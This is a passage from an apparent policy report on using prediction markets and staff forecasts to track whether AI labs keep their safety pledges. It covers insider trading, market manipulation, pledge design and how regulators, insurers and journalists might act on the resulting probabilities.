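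These figures don't show how many insiders traded. One person can open many wallets, and outsiders can copy an insider's bets. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective, a nonprofit, found 152 wallets that had made $8 million on Polymarket's military markets, but its co-founder David Szakonyi warned that big traders and bots often copy unusual bets, according to Inkl's *Polymarket faces fresh insider trading scrutiny* (2026). The wallets' 97.2% win rate is also less striking than it looks, because the study selected wallets that had won a long-shot bet.

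The bets on OpenAI that Wired described concerned product releases and Altman's job, not safety. Staff have had almost no markets for betting on safety commitments, so the lack of such bets doesn't mean they would avoid making them.

The browser bets also show that insiders may give little warning. An employee has good reasons to wait until the last moment, because plans can change and an early bet ties up money. If bets from 13 wallets came in 40 hours before a model's release, predicting that its system card would be missing, a journalist would have time to ask OpenAI about it, but nobody would have time to run a safety test the lab had skipped.

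### How informed traders drive others away

In 1985, the economists Lawrence Glosten and Paul Milgrom published a model of why other traders fear insiders. In a simple version, a market maker offers to sell breach contracts at one price and buy them at a lower one. Everyone outside the lab puts the chance of a breach at 10%. One trader in ten works at the lab and knows the outcome, and the others buy or sell at random.

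If the lab is going to break its pledge, the employee buys, so the chance that the next trader is a buyer is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 55%. If the lab is going to keep its pledge, the employee sells, and the chance falls to 45%. After someone buys, the market maker should therefore put the probability of a breach at

(0.1 × 0.55) / (0.1 × 0.55 + 0.9 × 0.45) = 12.0%.

After someone sells, the same calculation gives 8.3%. To break even, the market maker has to sell at 12.0 cents and buy at 8.3 cents. The gap grows quickly as the share of insiders rises.

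| Traders who know the outcome | Market maker buys at | Market maker sells at | Average loss for an uninformed buyer | Extra purchases needed to raise the estimate from 10% to at least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.3 cents | 12.0 cents | 2.0 cents | 11 |
| 50% | 3.6 cents | 25.0 cents | 15.0 cents | 2 |
| 90% | 0.6 cents | 67.9 cents | 57.9 cents | 1 |

An outside analyst who reads a lab's past system cards and puts the chance of a breach at 20% would buy a contract that pays $1 on a breach for 12 cents, but not for 25. When outsiders like her leave, insiders make up a larger share of the remaining traders, so the market maker again widens the gap between its buying and selling prices, and more outsiders leave. In the extreme case, only insiders are left, and nobody will trade with them.

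The last column of the table supports the opposite view. When half the traders know the outcome, two more purchases than sales are enough to raise the estimate to 50%. If the lab is going to break its pledge, reaching 50% takes about four trades on average, compared with about 110 when one trader in ten knows the outcome. Insiders therefore make the price accurate much faster, as long as outsiders keep trading.

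An automated market maker keeps outsiders in the market because it doesn't widen the gap between its buying and selling prices when insiders arrive. The sponsor bears the loss instead. In the earlier example of a subsidized market that opens at 10%, an employee certain that the resolver would find a breach could collect almost all of the sponsor's maximum loss of $23,026. A philanthropist might accept the loss as the price of the information, but would be paying lab staff to violate their confidentiality agreements.

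### What US law forbids

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US prediction markets, does not forbid all trading on private information. JD Supra's *Prediction Market Surveillance* notes that the CFTC's main anti-fraud rule, Rule 180.1, does not expressly prohibit insider trading, and that private information has always helped set prices in futures markets. For example, a farmer can trade wheat futures knowing that her own harvest has failed.

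The offense is misappropriation, which means trading on confidential information in breach of a duty to its source, according to a February 2026 CFTC advisory on prediction markets reprinted by Mondo Visione. A lab employee who has signed a confidentiality agreement owes the lab such a duty. *CFTC Cracking Down on Insider Trading in Prediction Markets*, in Today's General Counsel, reports that the CFTC can also pursue people who tip others, so she can't avoid the rule by passing the information to a friend.

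The CFTC brought its first insider-trading case over event contracts in April 2026, against the soldier Gannon Van Dyke. Prosecutors accuse him of using classified information to bet on the removal of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. He spent about $34,000 and allegedly made about $410,000 in profit. ABC News reported in *Jury selection starts in trial of soldier who placed Polymarket bets* (2026) that jury selection for his criminal trial began on 7 December. He has pleaded not guilty.

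The case against Google engineer Michele Spagnuolo is closer to a lab employee's situation. Prosecutors say he made more than $1.2 million on Polymarket, partly by betting on whom Google would name as its most searched person of 2025. According to Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026), his lawyers argue that US commodities law does not cover such bets, that the United States has no jurisdiction over a foreigner who bet on a foreign platform from Zurich, and that the information had no commercial value to Google. An engineer who bet that their lab would skip a safety test might also argue that the information had no commercial value, but this would be harder to argue if the test could delay a profitable model.

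Outside evaluators face the same temptation as staff to bet on confidential information. Tupikova (2026), in *KPMG Employee Reportedly Faces Charges Over Polymarket Bets on Audit Clients*, reported a case at an accounting firm. Evaluators embedded at AI labs will also learn things that traders would pay to know.

The extent of the CFTC's powers is still unclear. It depends largely on whether event contracts are "swaps", a legal category that includes contracts on events with potential economic consequences. In November, a federal judge in Manhattan ruled that one platform's sports contracts were not swaps, according to Tupikova's *Novig Contracts Are Not Swaps, New York Judge Rules* (2026). Van Dyke's lawyers failed to get his case dismissed on similar grounds. Todd Phillips, a financial regulation expert whom Wired interviewed about the Google case, expects the question to reach the Supreme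 Court.

It is easier to argue that a contract is a swap if it covers whether a lab will delay its best model than if it covers a football match, because a delay affects the lab's revenue. The argument is weaker for a contract on whether a lab will publish a routine report. But an employee would be unwise to rely on this distinction, since prosecutors have also charged Spagnuolo with wire fraud, which does not depend on whether the contract is a swap.

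Insider-trading rules do not cover traders who use their own information. Former congressman George Santos traded on whether he would attend the 2026 State of the Union address. Akin Gump's *CFTC Targets George Santos for Manipulative Trading* explains that these rules did not apply, so the CFTC pursued him for making misleading public statements to move the price. A lab that bet on its own plans would probably not be misappropriating information either, so a sponsor's rules should exclude the lab itself as well as its staff.

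### How platforms and Congress have responded

Kalshi bans insider trading and checks its users' identities. Its investigators search social media and employment records for links between suspicious traders and the events they bet on, according to ABC News' *'Survival is at stake'* (2026). The company opened more than 200 investigations in 2025 and exceeded that number in the first three months of 2026. In one case, it suspended a video editor for the YouTube star MrBeast for two years and fined him about $20,000, including $5,398 in profits, over bets on MrBeast's videos. His employer then fired him, Fortune (2026) reported.

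Screening works best when the platform has a list of people to exclude. Kalshi compares its users' names with federal records of paid campaign staff, but no public register lists everyone who knows about an AI lab's safety tests. Such a list would have to include contractors, evaluators, cloud providers and early customers. A sponsor could ask the lab to give the platform a confidential list, though it would still omit friends and relatives.

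Polymarket's chief executive, Shayne Coplan, once praised his platform for creating a "financial incentive to divulge information to the market", according to Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*. Tupikova's *Polymarket Referred Dozens of Its Own Traders to the Justice Department* (2026) reports that the company had referred dozens of its traders to the department by August 2026.

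From 29 January 2027, a new CFTC rule will require exchanges to collect data on traders' identities, as Tupikova reported in *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule* (2026). This should make insiders easier to find on US exchanges. It may do less on Polymarket's main platform, which a company based in Panama officially runs.

Bills in Congress have mostly addressed other problems. In November, the Senate passed the DEATH BETS Act, which would ban contracts on war, terrorism, assassination and individual deaths, but it still needs House approval (Grigera Naón, *Senate passes first-ever prediction market bill as Democrats turn up heat*, 2026). Another bill would stop members of Congress from betting on policy and elections (Revell, *New bill would ban lawmakers, their families from betting on prediction markets*, 2026). Neither bill would affect an ordinary contract on a lab's pledge.

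Platforms may stop offering contracts that insiders can easily exploit. Grigera Naón reports that Kalshi paused trading on what President Trump would say in public after those contracts raised concerns about insider trading. Federal officials had investigated whether a former White House teleprompter operator bet on words he knew were in Trump's speeches. A contract on a lab's release date has the same weakness, because a small group knows the date in advance.

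### What Anthropic's stock market listing adds

Anthropic's shares began trading publicly in November 2026, which gives its employees a second way to profit from what they know. An employee who learns that Anthropic will miss an important safety commitment could sell her shares before the news comes out. This would violate the securities law ban on insider trading if a reasonable investor would consider the information important. The market for the shares is far larger than any forecasting market on a commitment, so she could sell many shares without moving the price.

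The CFTC would probably still regulate a contract on whether Anthropic will publish a Risk Report on time. But a contract on a year-long pause might be a "security-based swap", a category in US law that includes contracts on events that directly affect a company's finances. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates these swaps, and ordinary investors can buy them only on a securities exchange. A sponsor should get legal advice before funding such a contract, whether or not the lab is publicly traded.

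The listing also gives employees better protection if they report a broken pledge. If Anthropic told investors it followed a safety procedure when it did not, it might have misled its shareholders. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of listed companies who report suspected shareholder fraud to a supervisor or a federal agency. The SEC can also pay a whistleblower 10–30% of the penalties it collects in a case worth more than $1 million. On a $10 million penalty, that is $1 million to $3 million, far more than anyone could win on a pledge market where only a few thousand dollars have changed hands.

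### Whether insiders should be free to trade

Hanson thinks insiders should trade. He told Fortune that "you want them trading" because the market exists to inform decisions (Hong, 2026, *Kalshi cracks down on insider trading*). Insiders do seem to know more. Hong also cites a study by the law professors Joshua Mitts and Moran Ofir, who found that the bets they examined won nearly 70% of the time and earned an estimated $143 million.

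The argument is strongest when a lab is hiding something. An anonymous bet could then serve as the kind of whistleblowing Abramowicz and Henderson had in mind, and the lab has a weak claim to confidentiality if it is hiding a broken promise to the public.

But the engineer would profit most by controlling when the public finds out. In the earlier example, the lab has a 30% chance of skipping a test, outsiders have a 20% chance of discovering a skipped test, and the breach contract costs 6 cents. An engineer who knows that the lab skipped the test values the contract at 20 cents. If she buys 1,000 contracts for $60, she can expect to collect $200. If she then tips off a journalist and raises the chance of discovery to 80%, she can expect $800. The bet gives her a reason to expose the breach, but also a reason to keep it secret until she has finished buying.

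A colleague could profit from keeping the secret. He could buy 1,000 of the opposite contracts for $940 and collect $1,000 if nobody discovers the skipped test before the deadline. If he also answers the auditors' questions, he would have a financial incentive to mislead them.

Trades can also reveal information that should stay secret for a while. If traders are betting on whether a lab will disclose a serious security flaw by June, attackers can infer from a sudden jump in the price that a flaw exists and start looking for it before the lab has fixed it. Sponsors should avoid such questions or ask them only after the lab has had time to fix the flaw.

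Labs would probably respond to insider trading by telling fewer employees about safety problems. That secrecy could do more harm than the market does good, because engineers outside the safety team may be the first to notice that a test was inadequate. Google kept some confidential goals out of its internal markets.

For safety commitments, these drawbacks outweigh the benefits of letting insiders bet. A price can be a sign that a lab is about to break a pledge, but an auditor needs to know which test the lab skipped and where to find the records. An employee can lawfully report those details.

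### Lawful ways to use the same knowledge

California's SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing or managing serious safety risks if they report certain dangers or violations of the law to the attorney general. The law requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks, so this protection can cover reports of a broken pledge if the pledge is part of the framework. These developers must also give the same employees an anonymous way to report internally and tell them each month what has happened to their report. However, the public learns nothing from these reports unless the attorney general acts.

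Anthropic's anonymous channel covers violations of its RSP. Under the May 2025 version, reports went to the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, or to the board if they concerned that officer's own conduct, and Anthropic promised a policy to protect staff from retaliation. Reporting through the channel is probably the fastest way to get a mistake corrected. Anthropic could make the channel easier for outsiders to judge by publishing how many reports it receives and confirms each year.

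Neither kind of report produces a probability. To get one, a lab could let its staff make confidential forecasts and let an outside organization publish only the combined result. The lab's permission would remove most of the legal problem, because misappropriation is a breach of duty to the source of the information. The outside organization would score each person's forecasts and pay small prizes for accuracy, so nobody would need to bet against a colleague.

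Publishing the average of employees' forecasts can easily reveal one person's answer. Suppose 20 employees all put the chance of a breach at 10%. When another employee joins, the published average rises to 13.8%. Anyone who knows who joined can calculate that person's answer: 21 × 13.8% − 20 × 10% ≈ 90%. Publishing the median instead avoids this, because it stays at 10%.

But the median can also hide the most important answers. If 37 employees say 10% and three who worked on the test say 90%, the median is 10% and even the average is 16%. The outside organization should therefore publish the median and show an embedded evaluator all the answers without names. The evaluator could then ask the lab for the test records without knowing who gave the high answers.

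| Route | What the public learns | Protection for the employee | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betting on a market | The price moved | None | Employees may delay or hide the news |
| Reporting inside the lab | Usually nothing | The lab's own policy | The lab investigates itself |
| Reporting to a regulator | The finding, if the regulator publishes one | Whistleblower laws | The regulator may take years or stay silent |
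| Confidential staff forecasts | A median probability on fixed dates | Anonymity and the lab's permission | A few informed answers can disappear in the median |

A lab's lawyers may resist staff forecasts, because a record that employees expected a breach could help someone sue the company. If the lab is publicly traded, the results could also move its share price, so it would have to publish them to everyone at once and stop anyone who had seen them early from trading its shares.

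Google's experience suggests that staff forecasts would at first be too hopeful about deadlines, so a fall in confidence would be more informative than the exact figure. If the median forecast for finishing a promised test on time drops from 85% to 60% in a quarter, outsiders have good reason to ask what changed, even if 85% was too high to begin with.

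## Guarding against manipulation and bad incentives

Once journalists and regulators pay attention to a forecast, the lab has a reason to influence it. The lab can trade to lower the market's estimate of the chance that it will break its pledge, follow only the letter of the pledge, or stop making promises that anyone could test. Traders may try to change the outcome for profit. Forecasters can also look wrong if their warning of a broken pledge leads people to prevent it.

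### Pushing the price down

Suppose a lab has a 30% chance of breaking a pledge. A contract that pays $1 if it does trades at 30 cents, in a market with an automated market maker and b set to $10,000. The lab or one of its investors can push the price down to 10 cents by buying 13,499 NO shares for 10,000 × ln(0.3/0.1) = $10,986. The buyer gains $2,513 if the lab keeps the pledge and loses the $10,986 if it doesn't, so the expected loss is 0.3 × 10,986 − 0.7 × 2,513 = $1,537. That is very little for a company to pay to make the risk look a third of its true size.

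The calculation assumes that nobody trades against the lab. A trader who knows the true risk can buy YES shares until the price is back at 30 cents, and expects to gain the $1,537 that the lab expects to lose. If the lab pushed the price down ten times and traders corrected it each time, the lab would have to put up $109,860 and could expect to lose $15,370 to them. In *A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy*, Hanson and Oprea (2009) use a mathematical model to argue that manipulators can make prices more accurate, because the chance to profit from them encourages other traders to become informed.

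This defense works only if someone outside the lab can get the relevant information. If the question is whether the lab ran an internal test, and the sponsor has excluded the employees and evaluators who know, the remaining traders may not realize that a price of 10 cents is too low.

Laboratory experiments conflict on whether manipulation makes prices less accurate. In an experiment published in 2006, Hanson, Oprea and David Porter paid some traders extra for pushing the price up. The other traders compensated by changing the offers they would accept, and prices were no less accurate. *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (Deck, Lin and Porter, 2011) presented contrary evidence. Experiments on real markets are more informative, since laboratory traders are typically students betting on abstract questions such as the number of balls in an urn.

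Rhode and Strumpf (2006), in *Manipulating Political Stock Markets*, found that prices recovered quickly after trades that contained no information about the election. During the 2000 US presidential campaign, one of them made 11 such trades on the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small real-money exchange, using a digit of the previous day's Dow Jones index to choose which party to back. The trades totaled $3,116, about 2% of all trading. Prices rose by an average of 4% in the first half hour, lost half of that gain within two hours and returned to normal within twelve. The effect lasted about a day when the trades covered two linked markets at once, as a real insider's might.

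Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, found much longer-lasting effects in a larger experiment on Manifold. They randomly assigned 817 markets to three groups, then raised prices by 5 percentage points in one group, lowered them by 5 points in another, and left the third alone. The initial 10-point gap between the first two groups was still about 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days. In a follow-up on 110 markets with real money, they moved prices by 4 points at an average cost of $15.72 per trade. Those prices seemed to recover faster, though the sample was too small to be sure.

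Markets on pledges are more like Manifold's, which had an average of 27 traders each when Rasooly and Rozzi intervened. Manifold's market on whether Anthropic's RSP would cause a pause had 29 traders. The Iowa market had about a thousand active investors and limited each person's stake to $500. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) points out that much of the evidence for accurate prices comes from exchanges with such limits, while newer platforms let some traders take positions worth millions. A sponsor should therefore expect the effect of a modest attempt to move the price to last for weeks. The lack of known attacks so far should not reassure sponsors, because the incentive to manipulate a market grows as the public comes to trust it (Rothschild and Sethi, 2015).

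A manipulator may want only a brief distortion. In October 2004, a trader's sales cut the price of a contract on George W. Bush's re-election on the exchange TradeSports from 54 to 10 in minutes. The price recovered within an hour, but the attack received wide press coverage. It cost about $20,000, a tenth of what Rhode and Strumpf say a full-page advertisement in the Wall Street Journal would have cost.

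### Making a false price less useful

The best safeguard is to publish a panel's forecast next to the market price. In Rasooly and Rozzi's experiment, 47% of the distortion disappeared within a week in markets whose question also appeared on Metaculus, compared with 23% in the others, although this difference could be chance (p = 0.096). If the panel's forecast is 30% and the market price is 10%, readers at least know that the gap needs explaining.

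The sponsor should also publish the average price over a week instead of the latest trade. If the price would otherwise be 30 cents, someone who holds it at 10 cents for one day lowers the weekly average only to about 27. *When Predictions Become News* recommends such averages and advises broadcasters to ignore markets where a small amount of money can move the price. It estimates that moving Kalshi's price on JD Vance winning the 2028 election from 30 to 33 cents would have taken just over $30,000, which would overwhelm any existing market on a lab's pledge.

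Averaging prices over time matters most when money or a decision depends on the price on a particular day. Protos' *Did a Polymarket trader rig election odds for a side bet?* describes accusations that traders pushed Polymarket's 2024 election odds to win bets in a second, $4 million market that settled on those odds.

Legal action is a weaker deterrent. The CFTC's chairman, Mike Selig, has said the agency would consider a case against anyone who artificially drives up a price, according to DeFi Rate's *Prediction Market Odds Are Shaping Political Narratives, Raising Manipulation Questions*. But investigators would have to distinguish manipulation from sincere confidence. When a French trader bet heavily on Donald Trump in 2024, some observers suspected an influence campaign, yet he had commissioned private polls and seems to have wanted a profit. An investor in a lab who buys NO shares could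 say, perhaps truthfully, that he trusts its safety team.

Even unfounded suspicions of manipulation do harm. In an experiment reported in *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets* (Choo, Kaplan and Zultan, 2021), managers who merely suspected manipulation made worse decisions because they relied too little on the price. A lab could exploit this distrust by calling an unwelcome price rigged, as Democrats did when their candidate trailed in the betting in 1916. The sponsor can make such claims easier to check by publishing how much of the trading comes from the few largest accounts.

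### When traders can change the outcome

A trader can also win by changing the event itself. In April 2026, an airport weather sensor used to settle Polymarket bets on the temperature in Paris gave suspicious readings. Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) reported that the contracts had attracted about $1.4 million and that the French weather service had complained to the police about tampering. Some users suspected that someone had warmed the sensor with a hairdryer (NPR, 2026). A study of 16,000 Polymarket contracts on Bitcoin's price over five minutes estimated that a small group earned $8.2 million by briefly moving the price just before the contracts ended (Castro, 2026, *Polymarket's Five-Minute Markets Open to Manipulation, Paper Finds*).

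Delaying a lab's report could be even easier. An employee who has to approve it could buy contracts that pay out if the report is late, then ask for one more round of edits. Outsiders would probably never know that the delay was deliberate.

Position limits reduce the reward for causing a breach, but a limit on money spent still allows large winnings on unlikely events. If a market with b = $10,000 opens at 5%, an employee can buy about 11,300 breach contracts for $1,000 and collect $11,300 by making the report late. A limit on the number of contracts caps the payout directly. The table shows how each limit affects this employee and how many accounts it would take to push a price from 30% to 10%, or back up.

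| Limit per person | Accounts needed to push the price from 30% to 10% | Accounts needed to restore it | Most the employee can collect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | No fixed limit |
| $1,000 | 11 | 3 | $11,300 |
| 2,000 contracts | 7 | 7 | $2,000 |
| Both | 11 | 7 | $2,000 |

Using both limits is the best compromise, although no well-informed trader can then correct the price alone. The limits work only if the platform checks identities, because otherwise one person can open 11 accounts.

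The ban on trading by lab staff should also cover everyone else who can affect the outcome or its resolution, including the sponsor's employees. According to Traders Union's *CFTC proposes rule framework for prediction markets*, Kalshi has introduced mandatory employment checks for traders in sensitive markets. These checks should make the exclusions easier to enforce.

Another way to reduce the reward is to make the payout depend on how late the report is. If a contract pays one-thirtieth of a dollar for each day of delay, up to a dollar, an employee with 2,000 contracts gains about $67, instead of $2,000, by holding up the report for a day. Disputes about time zones also matter much less.

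US exchanges may be reluctant to list contracts whose outcome a few people can decide, because they are allowed to list only contracts that are not readily susceptible to manipulation (Katten, *Game Plan or Game Changer*). In June 2026 the CFTC proposed rules that favor sports contracts on total results, such as a final score, over those that depend on one person's actions (Cahill, *CFTC Event Contract Proposal Outlines the Way Ahead for Prediction Markets*, 2026). A regulator could apply similar reasoning to a contract on when a lab's executives will approve a report.

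### How labs might change their pledges

A lab may prefer vague pledges if precise ones lead to embarrassing forecasts. Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, complained in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the new policy had replaced precise language with vague language throughout. For example, for several risks it calls for a "strong argument" that safeguards are sufficient, and Anthropic judges the strength of its own argument. He also wondered whether Anthropic called its roadmap items goals rather than commitments to avoid violating state laws. Forecasts are unlikely to have prompted the rewrite, since hardly anyone was trading on Anthropic's pledges, but they would give labs another reason to avoid precise wording.

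A lab could also make no pledge. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) studies this choice in a model of two developers racing for a prize. Each can follow safety precautions, which are slow and costly, or ignore them and risk a disaster that would wipe out its winnings. If ignoring the precautions makes development 1.5 times as fast and the chance of disaster is between 33% and 78%, the developers would do better overall by following them, but competition leads them not to.

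Han and colleagues then let the developers promise each other to be careful, and penalize only those who break that promise. This produces more careful behavior in that range than penalties without promises. Developers who decline to promise face no penalty, but they are still at a disadvantage because several of the model's strategies are careful only towards a partner who has also promised. A monitoring program that covers only labs with pledges creates no such disadvantage, so a lab can avoid the bad publicity by promising nothing.

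The sponsor can avoid discouraging pledges by asking the same question about every major lab, whether or not it has made one. Suppose forecasters give a lab with no pledge a 40% chance of releasing its next model without a system card, and give a lab with a pledge and a good record a 10% chance. The pledge then helps the second lab look reliable. The sponsor should also report a short delay as "kept late", so that labs don't avoid setting dates for fear of missing one by a day.

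Labs may still do only the minimum needed to meet the resolution criteria. If the criteria require only a system card on release day, a two-page card is enough. One remedy is to publish a list of 20 things a good card should contain, pick five at random after the card appears, and have reviewers grade those. Forecasters would predict the grade as well as the publication date. Since the lab would not know which five items the reviewers would grade, it would have to take all 20 seriously.

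The sponsor should not avoid forecasting just because labs might respond with vaguer pledges. With a precise pledge, employees know what the company expects and outsiders can show that it fell short, while a pledge too vague to break provides neither benefit. Forecasting would do real harm if it led a lab to drop a precise pledge it would otherwise have kept. To detect this early, the sponsor should also ask forecasters whether the lab will weaken its commitments.

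A question about whether a lab will weaken its safety policy has to be about a particular clause. For example, forecasters could predict whether, by a given date, Anthropic will allow itself to do something that a named clause in an archived version of its policy forbids. A council can settle the answer by comparing the two texts. "Will Anthropic change its policy this year?" would be less useful, because Anthropic has revised its policy about once every four months and forecasters would almost always answer Yes. Changes that tighten the clause should not count, because a lab should be free to make those without triggering a warning.

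### When a warning prevents the breach

A forecast can also be wrong because people believed it. *When Predictions Become News* discusses this problem in elections, where a candidate's apparent lead might keep supporters at home. The effect on voters seems to be small. In one experiment, researchers told some voters that a single vote had decided the previous election in their district, and turnout barely changed. A forecast could have more effect on a lab, because the lab's conduct depends on a few executives, who can react to one news story.

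Forecasters can partly allow for a lab's reaction to their forecast. Suppose a lab has a 60% chance of missing a deadline if nobody warns it, and every 10 percentage points in the published forecast lower that chance by 5 points. If the panel publishes 60%, the chance falls to 30% and the panel looks too pessimistic. If it publishes 40%, the chance falls to 40%, and the forecast is accurate.

Sometimes no published forecast can be accurate, because the lab responds to it. Suppose a lab has a 60% chance of missing a deadline if the published forecast of a miss is below 50%, but always meets the deadline if the forecast is 50% or higher. Any forecast below 50% is then too low, and any other forecast is too high.

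Scoring forecasts at several dates, including on an earlier milestone, gives forecasters credit for seeing the problem. Suppose a lab has promised to publish a test plan by 1 April and the results by 1 June. On 1 March, panel members forecast whether the plan will be late, and the sponsor keeps their answers secret until 1 April so that the lab cannot react to them. The plan is late. The panel then publishes its warnings about the results, and the lab adds staff and meets the June deadline. The table gives two panel members' Brier scores, where lower is better.

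| Date of forecast | Question | Outcome | Worried forecaster | Relaxed forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Will the plan be late? | Yes | 80%, scores 0.04 | 10%, scores 0.81 |
| 1 April | Will the results be late? | No | 60%, scores 0.36 | 10%, scores 0.01 |
| 1 May | Will the results be late? | No | 30%, scores 0.09 | 10%, scores 0.01 |
| Average | | | 0.16 | 0.28 |

If the sponsor scored only the forecasts about the results, the relaxed forecaster would look far better, although she had missed the problem. Scoring the milestone forecasts as well reverses the ranking. Scoring the May forecast also rewards the worried forecaster for noticing that the lab had responded, since staying at 60% would have worsened that score from 0.09 to 0.36.

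Secrecy means the lab and the public get no warning in March. That is acceptable here because two months remain after the plan is due, but it would not be if a dangerous release were a few weeks away. In that case, the sponsor can publish at once and ask a conditional question, such as whether the results will be late if the lab announces no extra staff or change of plan by 15 April. If the lab announces either, the question is void and the forecaster's score doesn't suffer.

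A reassuring forecast can also make a breach more likely. If a panel gives a breach only a 2% chance, journalists may stop checking, which makes it easier for the lab to break its pledge. Audits of randomly chosen pledges guard against this, because the lab can't assume that a low forecast means nobody will look.

### Who pays for the forecasts and who profits

A lab that funds forecasts about itself can bias them without placing a bet. It could choose questions about pledges it is sure to keep, set a low opening price in a market where few people will trade, or end its funding before a difficult deadline. If labs pay for forecasts, they should pay a fixed amount for several years into a common fund, and people with no ties to the labs should choose the questions, forecasters and resolvers.

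Philanthropists who sponsor forecasting markets can also have conflicts of interest. A sponsor who owns shares in a lab loses money if a warning lowers the share price, while a group that campaigns against the labs may welcome alarming forecasts. Sponsors should therefore publish their shareholdings, their grants to and from AI companies, and their reasons for choosing each question.

Platforms that charge transaction fees earn more when people bet more, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes of weather betting. A platform therefore has a reason to promote dramatic questions about pauses over dull ones about reports, and little reason to discourage trading that adds no information. The sponsor can weaken this incentive by paying the platform a flat fee for each question and asking it to waive transaction fees.

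News organizations that report the prices may also have a commercial interest in the platforms. CNN, for example, has a partnership with Kalshi. Masnick (2026) discusses a Wall Street Journal report that influencers hired by Polymarket had faked winning bets, and notes that the Journal's publisher has a deal with Polymarket (*Polymarket Says Its Markets Reveal The Truth*). The Journal published the story anyway, so a commercial tie need not corrupt coverage. Still, news organizations should disclose any deal with a platform when they quote its price on a lab's pledge.

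## Using the forecasts and testing whether they help

A forecast can improve a lab's conduct only if someone acts on it. Schwarz saw little sign of anyone acting on accountability markets, so a sponsor should ask likely users in advance what they would do in response to a forecast and what probability would lead them to do it. A trial could then test whether the forecasts are accurate and whether publishing them changes what labs do.

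### When a probability justifies action

Suppose a breach would cause harm h, and an action that costs c has a chance e of preventing it. If the probability of a breach is p, the action is worthwhile when p × e × h is greater than c, or equivalently when p is greater than c/(e × h).

For example, a lab's board could order an internal check that costs $20,000 and would prevent half of breaches. If a breach would cost the lab $1 million, the check is worthwhile when the forecast probability of a breach is above 20,000/(0.5 × 1,000,000) = 4%. Delaying a release might prevent 80% of breaches but cost $400,000, so it makes sense only when the probability is above 50%. A regulator would also count harm to the public, so it should want the delay at a lower probability than the board would.

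The probabilities below are rough judgments based on the same reasoning.

| User | Action | Chance of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator or evaluator | Request records or inspect | No fixed level; start with the commitments most at risk |
| Investor | Lower the estimated value of the lab | Any increase |
| Insurer | Require an audit before renewing cover | 20% |
| Board | Order an internal check | 5% |
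| Journalist | Ask the lab for an explanation | 20% |
| Large customer | Negotiate a right to end the contract | 10% |
| Large customer | Change supplier | 50% |

Boards can act earliest because they can see internal records. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) argues that internal auditors can provide ongoing oversight as AI systems change. A forecast could help those auditors decide what to check next. In the closest recorded case, a Google executive changed a hiring search after employees kept betting that it would fail.

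In February 2026, Intercontinental Exchange, which owns the New York Stock Exchange, began selling professional investors Polymarket probabilities matched to specific companies, according to its announcement, *ICE Launches Polymarket Signals and Sentiment Tool* (2026). The announcement doesn't mention safety commitments, but investors could use forecasts about those too. For example, if breaching a commitment would cut a lab's value by 5%, a rise in the probability of a breach from 10% to 30% would justify valuing the lab 0.2 × 5% = 1% lower.

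Insurers could charge riskier labs more. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose money if a specified AI disaster occurs and otherwise earn a high return paid by the developer. It estimates an expected loss of 2% a year and adds four to six times that amount to attract investors, so the developer would pay 10–14% of the sum covered each year. The rate would depend partly on an independent index of the developer's safety practices. If a forecast of broken commitments persuaded investors that the expected loss was 2.5% rather than 2%, and the added amount stayed at five times the expected loss, the developer's rate would rise from 12% to 15%, an extra $3 million a year on $100 million of cover.

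Nobody has shown how much a broken commitment raises the chance of a disaster. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* says underwriters need an observable signal that predicts how often losses occur and how large they are, and its author had seen no public demonstration of one for AI. Until someone demonstrates such a signal, insurers should use forecasts to decide when to ask for an audit, not to set premiums.

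Journalists already quote prediction markets on other subjects. Asterisk notes that the Financial Times reported Polymarket's odds on US inflation in March 2026, after the war with Iran escalated. Axios' *CNN strikes prediction data partnership with Kalshi* (2025) reported that CNN pays nothing for Kalshi's data but will not work with any other prediction market data provider. A sponsor who wants CNN to show a forecast of a lab's conduct might therefore have to run the market on Kalshi. Columbia Journalism Review's *The Problem with Binding News and Prediction Markets* (2026) warns that such deals give the platforms legitimacy while most of the terms are kept secret. A reporter can avoid much of this problem by treating a forecast as a reason to call the lab, then publishing what they learn from the call.

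Large customers seem to have had only scorecards to judge labs by so far. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that independent audits would save each customer from having to assess labs itself, and recommends that governments require audits when they buy AI systems. Audits are expensive, so a customer could wait to ask for one until a forecast gives cause for concern.

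### Choosing which commitments to inspect

Regulators and evaluators can rarely check everything, so they need a ranking of commitments by risk more than a threshold. In an invented example, labs break 10 of their 40 commitments, and an evaluator can check eight. Eight random checks would find 8 × 10/40 = 2 broken commitments on average. Checking the eight that forecasters consider most at risk would find 8 × 0.6 = 4.8 on average, if 60% of such commitments are broken.

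Workplace safety inspections suggest that gains of this size are possible. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and its state partners inspect fewer than 1% of the workplaces they oversee. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, studied an OSHA program that chose some workplaces at random, and found that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, or 9%. They estimated that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by using machine learning to find the workplaces where an inspection would help most, and nearly as many by choosing those with the most predicted injuries. These estimates come from past data. OSHA also had injury records from thousands of workplaces, while only a few labs make frontier models.

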